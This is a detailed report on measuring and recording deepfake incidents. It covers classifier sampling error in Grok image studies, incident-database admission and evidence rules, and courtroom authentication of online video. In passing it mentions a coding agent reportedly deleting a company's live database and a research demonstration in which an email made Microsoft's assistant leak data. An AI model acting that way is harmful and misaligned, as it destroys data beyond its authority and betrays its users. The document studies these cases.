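The reviewer didn't look at all the conversations the model left unflagged. To test the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of them flagged. The model had found about 98% of the true cases, so it seems to have missed one among the 100 unflagged conversations. The whole study had 47,398 unflagged conversations. If 1% of those were also missed cases, they would add about 470 cases and raise the share to 4%. One miss is too little evidence for a firm correction, but it shows why a classifier that does well on a balanced test can still miss many cases in real data.

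The same applies to the CCDH's 101 images. If its software had missed a third of the images that met the definition, the corrected estimate would be about 35,000. If a second reviewer decided that 20 of the 101 images showed adults, the original estimate would fall to about 18,700.

The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is also open to dispute. According to Engadget, it counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. This would include an ordinary beach picture, and perhaps the picture of Musk that started the surge. The CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images generated from text alone. It is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or of images made without consent.

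Bouchaud's figures show how much an estimate can depend on definitions and the period covered. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or under. A manual check of these found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. That is less than a third of the CCDH's figure for children, but the two studies covered different periods, and Bouchaud's 30 images included only women and girls, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

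The three researchers in the Delft study, Fontana and colleagues, sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. They also couldn't verify consent. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these cases lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%.

### When there is no list to sample

Often nobody has a list like the 4.6 million images. A method that ecologists use to count animals can then give a rough total from two incomplete collections. Suppose J. Marsh finds 60 reposts of the fake video of the local official, and a newspaper separately finds 40, of which Marsh has 12. She has found 30% of the newspaper's reposts. If she has also found 30% of all reposts, there were about 200.

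This works only if the two searches are independent. Popular reposts are easier for everyone to find, so the overlap is usually too large and the estimate too low. Reposts that disappeared within minutes may have had no chance of appearing in either collection.

### Counting news reports instead

Incident databases count incidents, however many images each one involves. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers around 3 million images in one entry. In a chart of incidents per month, it could count for no more than an entry about a single fake video. The entry's AI-generated summary also describes all the images as non-consensual, which the CCDH had not established.

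*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two databases and warned that they were probably unrepresentative of real harms in scope and frequency. What a database counts is affected by its admission rules and by what journalists choose to cover.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for some of these problems with methods that health agencies use on incomplete disease data. It analyzes 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, that the AI Incident Database recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. It adjusts the monthly counts for late reporting, public attention (measured by Google searches) and exposure (how much opportunity there was for harm).

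For self-driving cars, exposure can be measured in miles driven. Nobody has an equivalent figure for deepfakes, so the team used GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark, for eight open-source deepfake programs. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. Stars are a weak measure of use, because a programmer can star a project without ever running it, and someone who asks Grok to undress a woman doesn't need any of the eight programs.

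The study found that the adjusted signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, a state it calls "endemic and unmitigated". This result held under changes to several of the model's settings. The label is less certain because the study's more detailed scheme classifies the same months as "endemic and mitigated". The study also links the rise to the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but these came out in 2023, after the rise began.

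Its findings about policy are weaker still. It attributes a significant fall in risk to a TikTok policy of August 2020, but the database was then recording only about one deepfake incident every three to five months.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they measure reporting patterns rather than true rates. They conclude that a model can't determine the level of risk from such data alone, and that experts should combine the data with what they know about how people use the technology.

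Their comparison with self-driving car collisions supports this caution. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision, which provides an independent check on the news-based records. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. When the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but media coverage pushed up the incident database's figures.

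The deepfake data look more complete than they are because reports arrived quickly. For incidents after 2021, the median delay between event and report was one day, although a few late reports raised the mean to 17 days. About 98% of the incidents in the database were reported within four months.

But an incident has a reporting delay only if someone reports it. If 1,000 fakes circulate, the median delay is one day whether newspapers cover 30 or 900 of them the next day. Correcting for delay adds the cases that will be reported late but still omits those that will never be reported. A short delay may even be a sign that coverage is incomplete, because journalists often lose interest in a fake they didn't hear about at once.

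### What to save for a recheck

Others should be able to repeat a count after the posts have gone, but they can't rely on the platform for the data. Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X declined. They then collected the data through their own accounts, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules.

| Save | Details | Why it matters |
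|---|---|---|
| Sampling code | The program, its random seed, and the full list or a description of how the team obtained it | Shows that nobody picked the sample to get a result |
| Identifiers | Post number, image address, posting time, and the result of each later check | Lets others match posts with platform records and measure removals |
| Coding rules | The definition, borderline examples in words, the model's version and its exact prompt | Lets others apply the same test, or a stricter one |
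| Labels | Every decision by each person and model, including negative ones and disagreements | Lets others estimate false alarms and misses |
| Restricted sample | Random files from both the flagged and unflagged groups, where keeping them is lawful | Lets others judge the images for themselves |

It is a good idea to hash and timestamp the list and the chosen sample before anyone starts classifying. Image addresses are worth recording separately because, according to Engadget, images stayed available at their direct addresses after X removed the posts.

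The choice of model also affects whether others can repeat the work. Fontana and colleagues ran an openly available model on their own computers and put their prompts online, so others can run it again. A company may change or withdraw a model it hosts, such as the version of Gemini that Bouchaud used.

Some of this material could harm people if it became public. A list of post numbers or image addresses might lead strangers to the victims. Fontana and colleagues anonymised usernames and identifiers before storing them, which protects people but makes it harder for others to match the records with the original posts. Another option is to publish the labels with random reference numbers and leave the key with an independent custodian, who can also hold any adult images that are lawful to keep.

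The restricted sample needs many unflagged files. If a reviewer checked 100 of the CCDH's other 19,899 images and found no missed images of children, there could still be about 600 in the rest. The reviewer would have to check about 1,200 and find none to be reasonably confident that the total missed was below 50.

Only the police or another authorised body could do this check on images of children, but researchers can still publish the code, rules and labels.

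## Writing the incident record

Most people who want to know about the fake video of the local official will read a database's incident record, not J. Marsh's files. The editor who writes the record has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for an entry, and then show readers which parts are uncertain.

That editor usually has less information than Marsh. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have nothing like aviation's established system for investigating accidents.

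### Reports and incidents

The AI Incident Database calls its admission criteria adaptive because its editors keep adding to them as new kinds of case appear. Atherton and McGregor distinguish reports from incidents in the version of 1 October 2026. A report is a source, such as an article or a court filing, with its own title, author, date and text. An incident is the editors' summary of one event and may have many reports attached. If a second newspaper covers the official's video, or the official sues, the editor normally adds a report to the existing incident.

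A campaign can have its own incident, and parts of it can have separate ones. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes Incident 1236, which covers a long-running investment fraud called Quantum AI, and Incident 1207, which covers a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys used in that fraud. But editors shouldn't create a new incident for every post in a campaign.

Before creating an incident, the editor asks five questions:

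1. Is there a specific event? A general trend or risk is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but the source has to establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or did something outside the system narrowly prevent it?
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential event, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without speculating.

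For the third question, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. The word "probably" matters for deepfakes. Someone could have hired an impersonator to play the official, but few people would go to that trouble to influence a local vote.

The fourth question excludes a lot of synthetic content. Atherton and McGregor would include a false AI-generated video of a candidate that led to an official complaint, but usually not a clearly labelled parody. They would also include a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped just before the victim sent the money. Misleading or offensive political content doesn't qualify without a documented effect on somebody or something.

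### Choosing the main source

The editor then picks a main source for the incident, in this order of preference:

1. A primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable address.
3. A specialised or local source with facts that appear nowhere else.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

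The guide warns against using reposts and screenshots of unknown origin. If sources are equally good, the editor should choose the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall.

This order suits readers, who need a stable page they can open, but it works less well for content that has disappeared. A newspaper article based on one screenshot would rank second, while a viewer's post containing a recording of the whole story would rank fourth. Marsh can help by publishing a short technical report on her capture, which an editor could treat as an independent report.

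First-hand accounts can be very informative. The AI Incident Database has stored an engineer's almost hour-by-hour account of how a command wiped a production database and how long the data took to restore. But outsiders often can't check such accounts. Incident 1246 concerns a video meeting in which, according to DNB Bank, scammers used live deepfakes of its chief executive and finance chief to request a multimillion-dollar transfer. The bank says it recognised the attempt and stopped it. The bank is a good source on what its staff saw, but the public record doesn't let other people examine the faces in the meeting.

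### What happens to the video

Atherton and McGregor treat entering a report as a way of preserving evidence. Editors who copy a source's text remove advertisements and menus but must not paraphrase or "improve" the story. In November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database displayed a bulletin from Colombia's Supreme Court as a report on a conviction drafted prematurely, apparently with AI. The report kept the bulletin's unhelpful title, "Relevant", and its summaries of unrelated cases.

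The guide has much looser requirements for media. A report has a field for the address of an image, preferably one from the source. Otherwise editors can use a picture of the system, organisation or place. The database hosts copies of report images, but the image attached to a deepfake report may be a portrait of the victim. The guide describes no field for a video, sound recording or hash. If conversion to plain text is unusually difficult, it advises keeping the original file or saved page when possible so that another editor can check the text.

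A public database could record whether anyone has a copy of each fake. It can't reasonably be expected to store every fake itself, since many are intimate images or under someone else's copyright.

### Dates and wording

An incident's date should be the day the harmful event happened, which for a deepfake is normally the day someone first distributed it. If that day is unknown, the editor can use the date of the earliest known harm, then of a lawsuit or investigation, then of the first public report, and, as a last resort, the publication date of the main source.

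The date field doesn't show how precise the date is. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the incidents added from May to July. Of the first 119 with dates, 14 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about four expected by chance. Some of these dates are real, but others probably mean only that the incident happened some time that month. A researcher looking for a story that was online for nine hours needs to know which dates are exact.

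Titles should make sense to someone who has never heard of the town or the people involved, and they should reflect the strength of the evidence. If a company admits an event happened, the editor can state it directly. If a court finds a violation, the editor should state the finding and may name the court. If a case settles without an admission, the editor should still call the claims "alleged". When people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the editor should attribute the judgement to whoever made it, and a detector's result alone may not be enough to state AI origin as fact. The guide also tells editors not to guess from a picture's style which company made the tool, and to use "voice cloning" only if a source establishes that someone imitated a particular voice.

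Many incident titles contain two hedges. In the title of Incident 1549, "Purported Deepfake of Taoiseach Micheál Martin Reportedly Promoted Quantum AI Investment Scam", "Purported" applies to the video's AI origin and "Reportedly" to what the video did. By contrast, the title of Incident 1479 states without hedging that ChatGPT generated a picture of a nonexistent homeless man that somebody used in false crime reports.

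Calling a claim "purported" is better than using the same confident tone everywhere. But the word could mean that a forensic laboratory was nearly certain or that a reporter thought the mouth looked odd. Readers have to open the reports to find out which, and the answer may not be there.

### Correcting a record

Later reporting sometimes undermines the basis of an incident, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged or that a supposed deepfake was genuine. In such cases, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding material or to revise the record. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, the editor may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

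Removing an incident keeps the collection accurate, but readers who have already cited it need to know what happened to it. It would be better to leave a page at the old address marked "withdrawn", with the date and the reason. Downloaded copies of the database also keep errors that editors later correct in the live version, so anyone who analyses a download should give its date and check important cases on the site.

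A false claim that a video is fake can also be an incident. In Incident 1495, Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a deepfake amid rumours about whether he was alive. The database records this as Grok's error. An editor who relied on Grok's output would have wrongly recorded the video as a deepfake.

### A stricter registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages. The catalogue excludes deepfakes, so the official's video wouldn't qualify, but its evidence rules would be useful for synthetic content.

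The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates reduced these to 487 records. Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports the event. The team preferred a source close to the event, such as the company, a researcher or a court. If the original source was unavailable, a secondary report could support a medium-confidence record. There are 457 high-confidence records and 30 medium-confidence ones. Another 52 leads had no retrievable support, so the team kept them separate and left them out of its statistics.

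A quotation shows readers exactly which words the editor relied on. But as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it proves only that a source made a claim. The claim may be wrong in its details, and "high confidence" doesn't mean that anyone reproduced the event.

The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts a coding agent's reported deletion of a company's live database as harm. It does not count researchers' demonstration that an email could make Microsoft's assistant leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The same distinction would help with deepfakes, by separating a politician's voice cloned in a laboratory to show what a tool can do from a cloned voice used to call voters.

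A second reviewer checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. The paper discloses that the team's employer sells security products for AI agents. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when the team froze the data in September.

### Automated and specialised databases

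The OECD monitor relies mostly on software. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or neither. They also classify the individual articles, and if those labels differ from the first decision, the system uses the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the system chooses partly by how highly their outlets rank in their countries.

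The OECD's monitor covers far more events than human editors could. In September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached only 1,814 by November. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the monitor's figure includes hazards. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories it uses. Several articles may repeat the same mistake, in which case a majority vote among them adds no evidence.

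Corrections are a particular problem because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The software writes the summary when the event enters the monitor. If a forensic analyst clears a video two weeks later, readers may find the original accusation in one record and the correction in another. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

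AIAAIC is an independent repository that covers controversies as well as incidents. According to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. Anyone can submit a case, but only premium members can access the data on impact. An older comparison, *Why We Need to Know More*, lists year, country, sector and operator among AIAAIC's fields. These are enough to find a case, but a year is too vague for tracing a short-lived post.

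The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers only synthetic media connected with politics and public debate. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* uses it as an example of how specialists can handle many similar incidents with more expertise. The database also includes false allegations of deepfakes, so an editor who learns that a disputed recording is genuine can relabel the entry instead of deleting it.

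| Database | How an event gets in | What supports the record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors apply five questions | Full text of one or more reports |
| Agent Incident Registry | Human curator; deepfakes excluded | A retrieved source and an exact quotation |
| OECD monitor | Software groups and classifies news | News articles and an AI-written summary |
| AIAAIC | Manual selection, with public submissions | Public sources |

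### How strict should admission be?

A database that required a saved file for every deepfake would contain fewer errors, but it would also exclude many real victims. In Incident 1482, a Washington man reportedly lost $13,000 after hearing what seemed to be his daughter's voice. Most such calls leave no recording, so the requirement would leave out much of the voice-cloning fraud that families experience, while keeping the advertisements that fraudsters post in public.

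Even a rule that requires only a published source favours events that interest journalists. The usual searches can also miss cases that the press covered. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo. Atherton warns that the cluster partly reflects this search, so it doesn't show that Kosovo had an unusual number of deepfakes. Similar searches elsewhere might find just as many, but they wouldn't find a nine-hour story that no newspaper mentioned.

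Loose admission standards can also spread errors, because other projects reuse the records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity. The system's results have appeared in Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report. A mistaken deepfake report could therefore become part of a published trend without anyone rechecking the video.

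The best compromise is to admit cases fairly freely, label the evidence carefully and let users choose which records to count. The registry's separate store of unsupported leads is a good start. A deepfake database could keep such leads longer and recheck them, since a viewer may come forward with a recording months later. Leads that accuse a named person should stay private until there is better evidence.

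### Why companies seldom share incidents

Companies could fill many of the gaps, but few contribute. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this largely to liability. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and an incident report is a written account of harm. If a company documents what went wrong and why, the plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain the document and use it against the company.

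The risk became more obvious to technology companies in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar cases waiting. According to McGregor, many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. A researcher who asks a company for its "AI incidents" may therefore get nothing, and might do better to ask for complaints or abuse reports about a particular video.

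McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would give outsiders no new evidence. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal and less controversial. Mandatory reporting under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 covers only the most serious or safety-critical cases, so it would probably miss a fake video of a local official.

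Liability is a plausible explanation, but probably not the only one. Companies also have to protect users' privacy, and they would want to avoid bad publicity even if nobody could sue. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in more companies contributing.

### The invented case under two sets of rules

Suppose that the official complains to the election authority and a local newspaper covers the complaint. The AI Incident Database's editor could then write an entry like this:

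| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Purportedly AI-Generated Video Reportedly Showed Local Official in [Town, Country] Giving Fabricated Speech Before Vote |
| Date | 16 June 2026 |
| Description | The day before a local vote, a social media account reportedly posted a video of the official giving a speech that the official denies making. The newspaper described it as AI-generated. It disappeared after about nine hours, and the official complained to the election authority. |
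| Developer | Blank |
| Deployer | Social media account operators |
| Harmed party | The official; public officials |
| Systems | Synthetic media technology; social media platforms |
| Editor's note | AI involvement rests on the newspaper's account. Nobody has publicly identified the model. |

Even if the registry accepted deepfakes, its rules would produce a different result because they focus on how close the source is to the event.

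| What survives | AI Incident Database | Agent Incident Registry's evidence rules |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh's capture and published technical report, plus the article | Incident with two reports | High confidence, with a quotation from Marsh |
| The screenshot and the article | Incident with one report | Probably medium confidence, with a quotation from the article |
| The forwarded clip, with no published account | No incident yet | Unsupported lead |

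Readers don't learn enough about the video under either set of rules. The AI Incident Database's title and description could be identical in the first two rows, although Marsh has the whole file in one and the newspaper has a single frame in the other. The registry's grade would distinguish them, but one grade can't show that the evidence that the post existed is much better than the evidence for who was behind it.

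### Fields that would help

Five additions would fix most of this: the capture method, the file's hash, who holds the file, a confidence level for each of the five claims, and whether the content is still available. The table uses the same four confidence levels that apply to AI origin.

| Field | Marsh's capture | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Capture method | Browser recording and direct download, 16 June, 12:41 to 12:49 UTC | Screenshot by an unnamed viewer, time unknown |
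| Hash | Video 9c41…e07b, timestamped at 12:52 | Hash of the screenshot, from the day the newspaper received it |
| Custodian | Marsh's organisation; access on request | The newspaper |
| Confidence: existence | Probable; one capture, and no reply from the platform yet | Possible; the screenshot could be a forgery |
| Confidence: fidelity | Established since 12:52, probable before then | Undetermined; one frame and no sound |
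| Confidence: AI origin | Probable; altered March footage and signs of voice cloning | Undetermined |
| Confidence: attribution | Undetermined; account number known, operator unknown | Undetermined; account name only |
| Confidence: harm | Possible; the official reports damage to reputation, but nobody has evidence about votes | The same |
| Availability | Story gone by 17:00 on 16 June; full copy with custodian, checked 18 June | Story gone; no full copy known |

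A forensic analyst can use the custodian field to find someone to contact, but the database may need to keep that person's name private if the file is an intimate image.

Goals, Methods and Failures, a classification scheme that specialists have applied to some of the AI Incident Database's records, already grades claims separately, marking technical details as "known" or "potential". Annotators also save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Editors could do the same when recording a deepfake, adding a sentence after each grade to explain it.

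That sentence matters because people often disagree about grades. In the MIT pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated several kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The sample was small, and the reviewers were rating severity rather than confidence, but the result is a good reason not to publish "probable" on its own.

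The main objection to the new fields is the extra work. Editors of the AI Incident Database added about 50 incidents a month in the summer of 2026, and most of their sources probably contain no hash or capture log. The fields should therefore be optional, and whoever submits the case should fill them in where possible. Most would be empty at first. The Agent Incident Registry has similar gaps. The sources for 390 of its 487 records don't show whether safeguards worked, and Kumar and colleagues mark such gaps as unknown instead of guessing.

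A deepfake database should also distinguish "unknown" from "nobody kept a copy" and "deleted at the victim's request". An analyst might keep looking for a file if its status is unknown, but should leave the victim alone if they asked for it to be deleted.

Separate grades also make corrections easier. If the maker of the official's video later proves that an impersonator supplied the voice and that the pictures were edited without AI, the record's editor can withdraw the claim of AI origin and move the record out of the AI collection. The evidence that the account posted the video, and that Marsh's copy is faithful, would be unaffected.

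## Using the material in court

Suppose the police identify a suspect in the case of the fake video of the local official, and the official sues that person. Lawyers on both sides will examine J. Marsh's files, and one side will want to keep them out of evidence.

Admissibility is whether a judge or jury may consider an item. Weight is how persuasive they find it. The standard of proof is how sure they must be before deciding against someone. It applies to the facts that the law requires a party to prove, not to each exhibit. A blurry clip, a payment to a voice-cloning service and a witness who saw the suspect editing might each leave doubt but together be enough to convict him. A jury might also accept that Marsh's video is an exact copy of the post, yet acquit because nobody had shown who ran the account.

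### Online video in war-crimes trials

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has professional judges and no jury, and its rules exclude very little. Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets judges rule on an item after considering:

1. Relevance: whether it makes a disputed fact more or less likely.
2. Probative value: how reliable it is, and how much it would help to settle that fact.
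3. Prejudice: whether using it would make the trial unfair, for example because the defence has no way to test it.

The judges weigh these against each other and don't require a particular form of proof. They often let both sides submit almost everything and don't assess it until the final judgment, so an investigator may wait years to learn whether her video mattered. Article 69(7) also lets the judges exclude evidence obtained by violating human rights, if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability or using it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings.

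In August 2017 the ICC issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people in and around Benghazi. It was the court's first warrant to rest largely on videos from social media. The videos covered seven incidents, and some seemed to show him shooting prisoners himself. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, not the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. Al-Werfalli never appeared before the court, and judges ended the case after his death in 2021, so no defence lawyer tested the videos at trial.

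National courts have gone further. In February 2017 a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life in prison for taking part in the killing of seven captured soldiers. The New York Times had published a video of the killings in 2013 and at first dated it about a year too late. The date was crucial at the trial because Sakhanh said he had carried out the sentence of a rebel court. Other online material helped to show that the rebels had captured the men less than two days before the killings, and the judges did not believe that a fair trial could have taken place in that time.

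In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. The evidence included online photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road. Russia's defence ministry had called some of the videos fabricated, but the judges could compare them with intercepted calls and phone-mast data. In July 2025 a Stockholm court gave Osama Krayem a life sentence for his part in the murder of a Jordanian pilot. Islamic State had filmed its members burning the pilot to death and had published the video.

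Online video has been effective in these courts when other evidence supported it. Except in the MH17 case, the parties argued more about what the accused had done and why than about whether a video was fake.

### Authentication under American rules

American courts have more formal rules, partly because juries decide many cases. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. The judge doesn't have to be convinced. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Marsh could meet it by testifying that she opened the story and downloaded the file. She could also point to distinctive details, such as the account number in the page's source code.

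Two rules in force since December 2017 may spare her a trip to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates, if a qualified person certifies that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy matches, usually by comparing hashes. For Marsh's video, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

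1. A technician hashes the copy meant for the court and compares the result with the hash of the evidentiary copy.
2. The technician signs a 902(14) certificate giving the files, the method and the result.
3. Someone who understands the capture software signs a 902(13) certificate explaining how it records a page.
4. The lawyer sends the other side written notice before the trial, with a fair chance to inspect the files and certificates.

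The first certificate proves only that the exhibit matches the file in Marsh's store. The second supports the method she used to make the file. Neither shows who ran the account, and the other side can still object on other grounds, such as unreliability. A certificate from the platform has similar limits. In United States v. Browne (2016), an appeals court held that Facebook's certificate was not enough to authenticate chats as the defendant's, but that the other evidence in the case was.

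Recordings also have to satisfy the "best evidence" rule, which generally requires a party to produce the original or a duplicate to prove what a recording contains. A duplicate is acceptable unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. If the originals are gone, and the party didn't destroy them in bad faith, witnesses may describe what they saw or heard. This could help with a social media story that disappeared before anyone saved it, though a description of a voice is a poor substitute for a recording of it.

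Investigators sometimes end up with only a duplicate by accident. In an Iowa assault case (appeal opinion on FindLaw), a shop sent the police the wrong section of its surveillance footage. The detective noticed too late to get the right one, so prosecutors had to rely on an officer's body-camera recording of the video. The defence objected to it under both rules. A researcher should play any file on the day she receives it, while the sender may still have the rest.

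### When one side suggests that a video is fake

The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with the possibility of a deepfake in State v. Amyda, decided on 9 October 2026 and described in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant. The police never recovered the recording device and couldn't establish the video's digital history.

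The defendant argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the video was made. He also argued that the video was a copy of doubtful authenticity, because AI can produce convincing fabrications. The trial court admitted the video anyway, and a jury convicted him of third-degree sexual abuse.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's detailed testimony was sufficient. It also rejected the second argument, because the defence lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court accepted that the risk of AI fabrication was growing, but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about the original.

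New York's highest court had taken a stricter view in February, in the child-protection case *Matter of M.S.* A family court had concluded, largely from recordings made by a hacked security camera, that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse. An appeals court agreed, treating doubts about the recordings as affecting only how much weight they deserved. The highest court ruled 4–3 that the recordings were inadmissible, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*. The majority was troubled by the bizarre way the clips came to light and the long gap between their creation and recovery. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* adds that the majority thought deepfakes had made it less safe to authenticate a video by matching its details to what a witness remembers.

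The Iowa court accepted much the same method. The facts differed, and neither court binds the other, but a researcher can't predict which approach a judge will take. A capture with a dated hash and a named collector would help under the New York approach, because it leaves no long gap to explain.

Other courts have also rejected unsupported claims of fakery. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* (Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht) mentions the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and a lawsuit in which Tesla's side suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. In R. v. Medow, an Ontario court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that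 new guidance for Canadian judges cites this case and advises them neither to accept such a claim merely because deepfakes exist nor to dismiss it without consideration.

American judges can also stop lawyers from encouraging a general distrust of recordings. Furman's report cites an appeals court that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration showing how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. It also cites a 2021 decision that overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

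### Two proposed federal rules

Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. Someone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. That standard is higher than usual, and testimony from a witness who recognised the scene would not ordinarily meet it, since the witness might have been fooled too. The Amyda defence would have failed at the first step because it had no evidence about the particular video.

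The committee decided in May 2026 that the rule wasn't needed for now, but is keeping a draft ready in case that changes. One reason was a survey of federal judges in which only fifteen reported dealing with deepfake issues. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 931, so the fifteen were about 1.6%. But the judges could report only cases where somebody raised the issue, so the survey would have missed successful fakes.

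Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees is the output of AI. If such output amounts to an expert opinion and a party offers it without an expert, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. A detector score for the official's video is an example. The judge would consider whether anyone had validated the detector in similar conditions, whether others could reproduce the result, and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the detector. The revised draft says the party must ordinarily provide an expert. The score Marsh obtained by uploading a compressed clip to a website would have little chance of being admitted.

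The committee published the first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. In May the committee revised the draft but didn't publish it for a second round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

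The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, American judges have to use the existing rules.

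### Offering a fake as a fake

Most of this law assumes that one side offers a recording as genuine and the other calls it fake. In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, for example, the plaintiffs in a California civil case offered a deepfake of a witness as real testimony, and the judge threw out their case in September 2025. According to a later opinion on FindLaw, the case was apparently one of the first in which a trial court faced deepfake video.

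In Marsh's case, by contrast, the prosecutor would be offering a fake video. Rule 901(a) still works, because the test is whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. The prosecutor would say that this is the video the account posted on 16 June, and Marsh's testimony and log support that claim. Authentication doesn't depend on whether the official gave the speech. The prosecutor can prove separately that the speech was fabricated, using the official's testimony and the March footage.

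The evidence that authenticated the video in Amyda wouldn't work the same way here. The official may recognise the room, the tie and even the hand movements, but that doesn't show the account posted this file. The useful witnesses are people who watched the story on 16 June and can confirm that Marsh's copy is what they saw. Their memories would matter even more if only the forwarded clip survived, since its first words are missing.

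In American law, hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The prosecutor offers the fake speech only to show that someone published it, so it is not hearsay. A comment such as "I watched this at lunch and I'm not voting for him now" needs more care. The part about voting may be admissible as evidence of the viewer's intentions at the time, but the part about watching at lunch may be hearsay if the prosecutor uses it to prove when the video was online.

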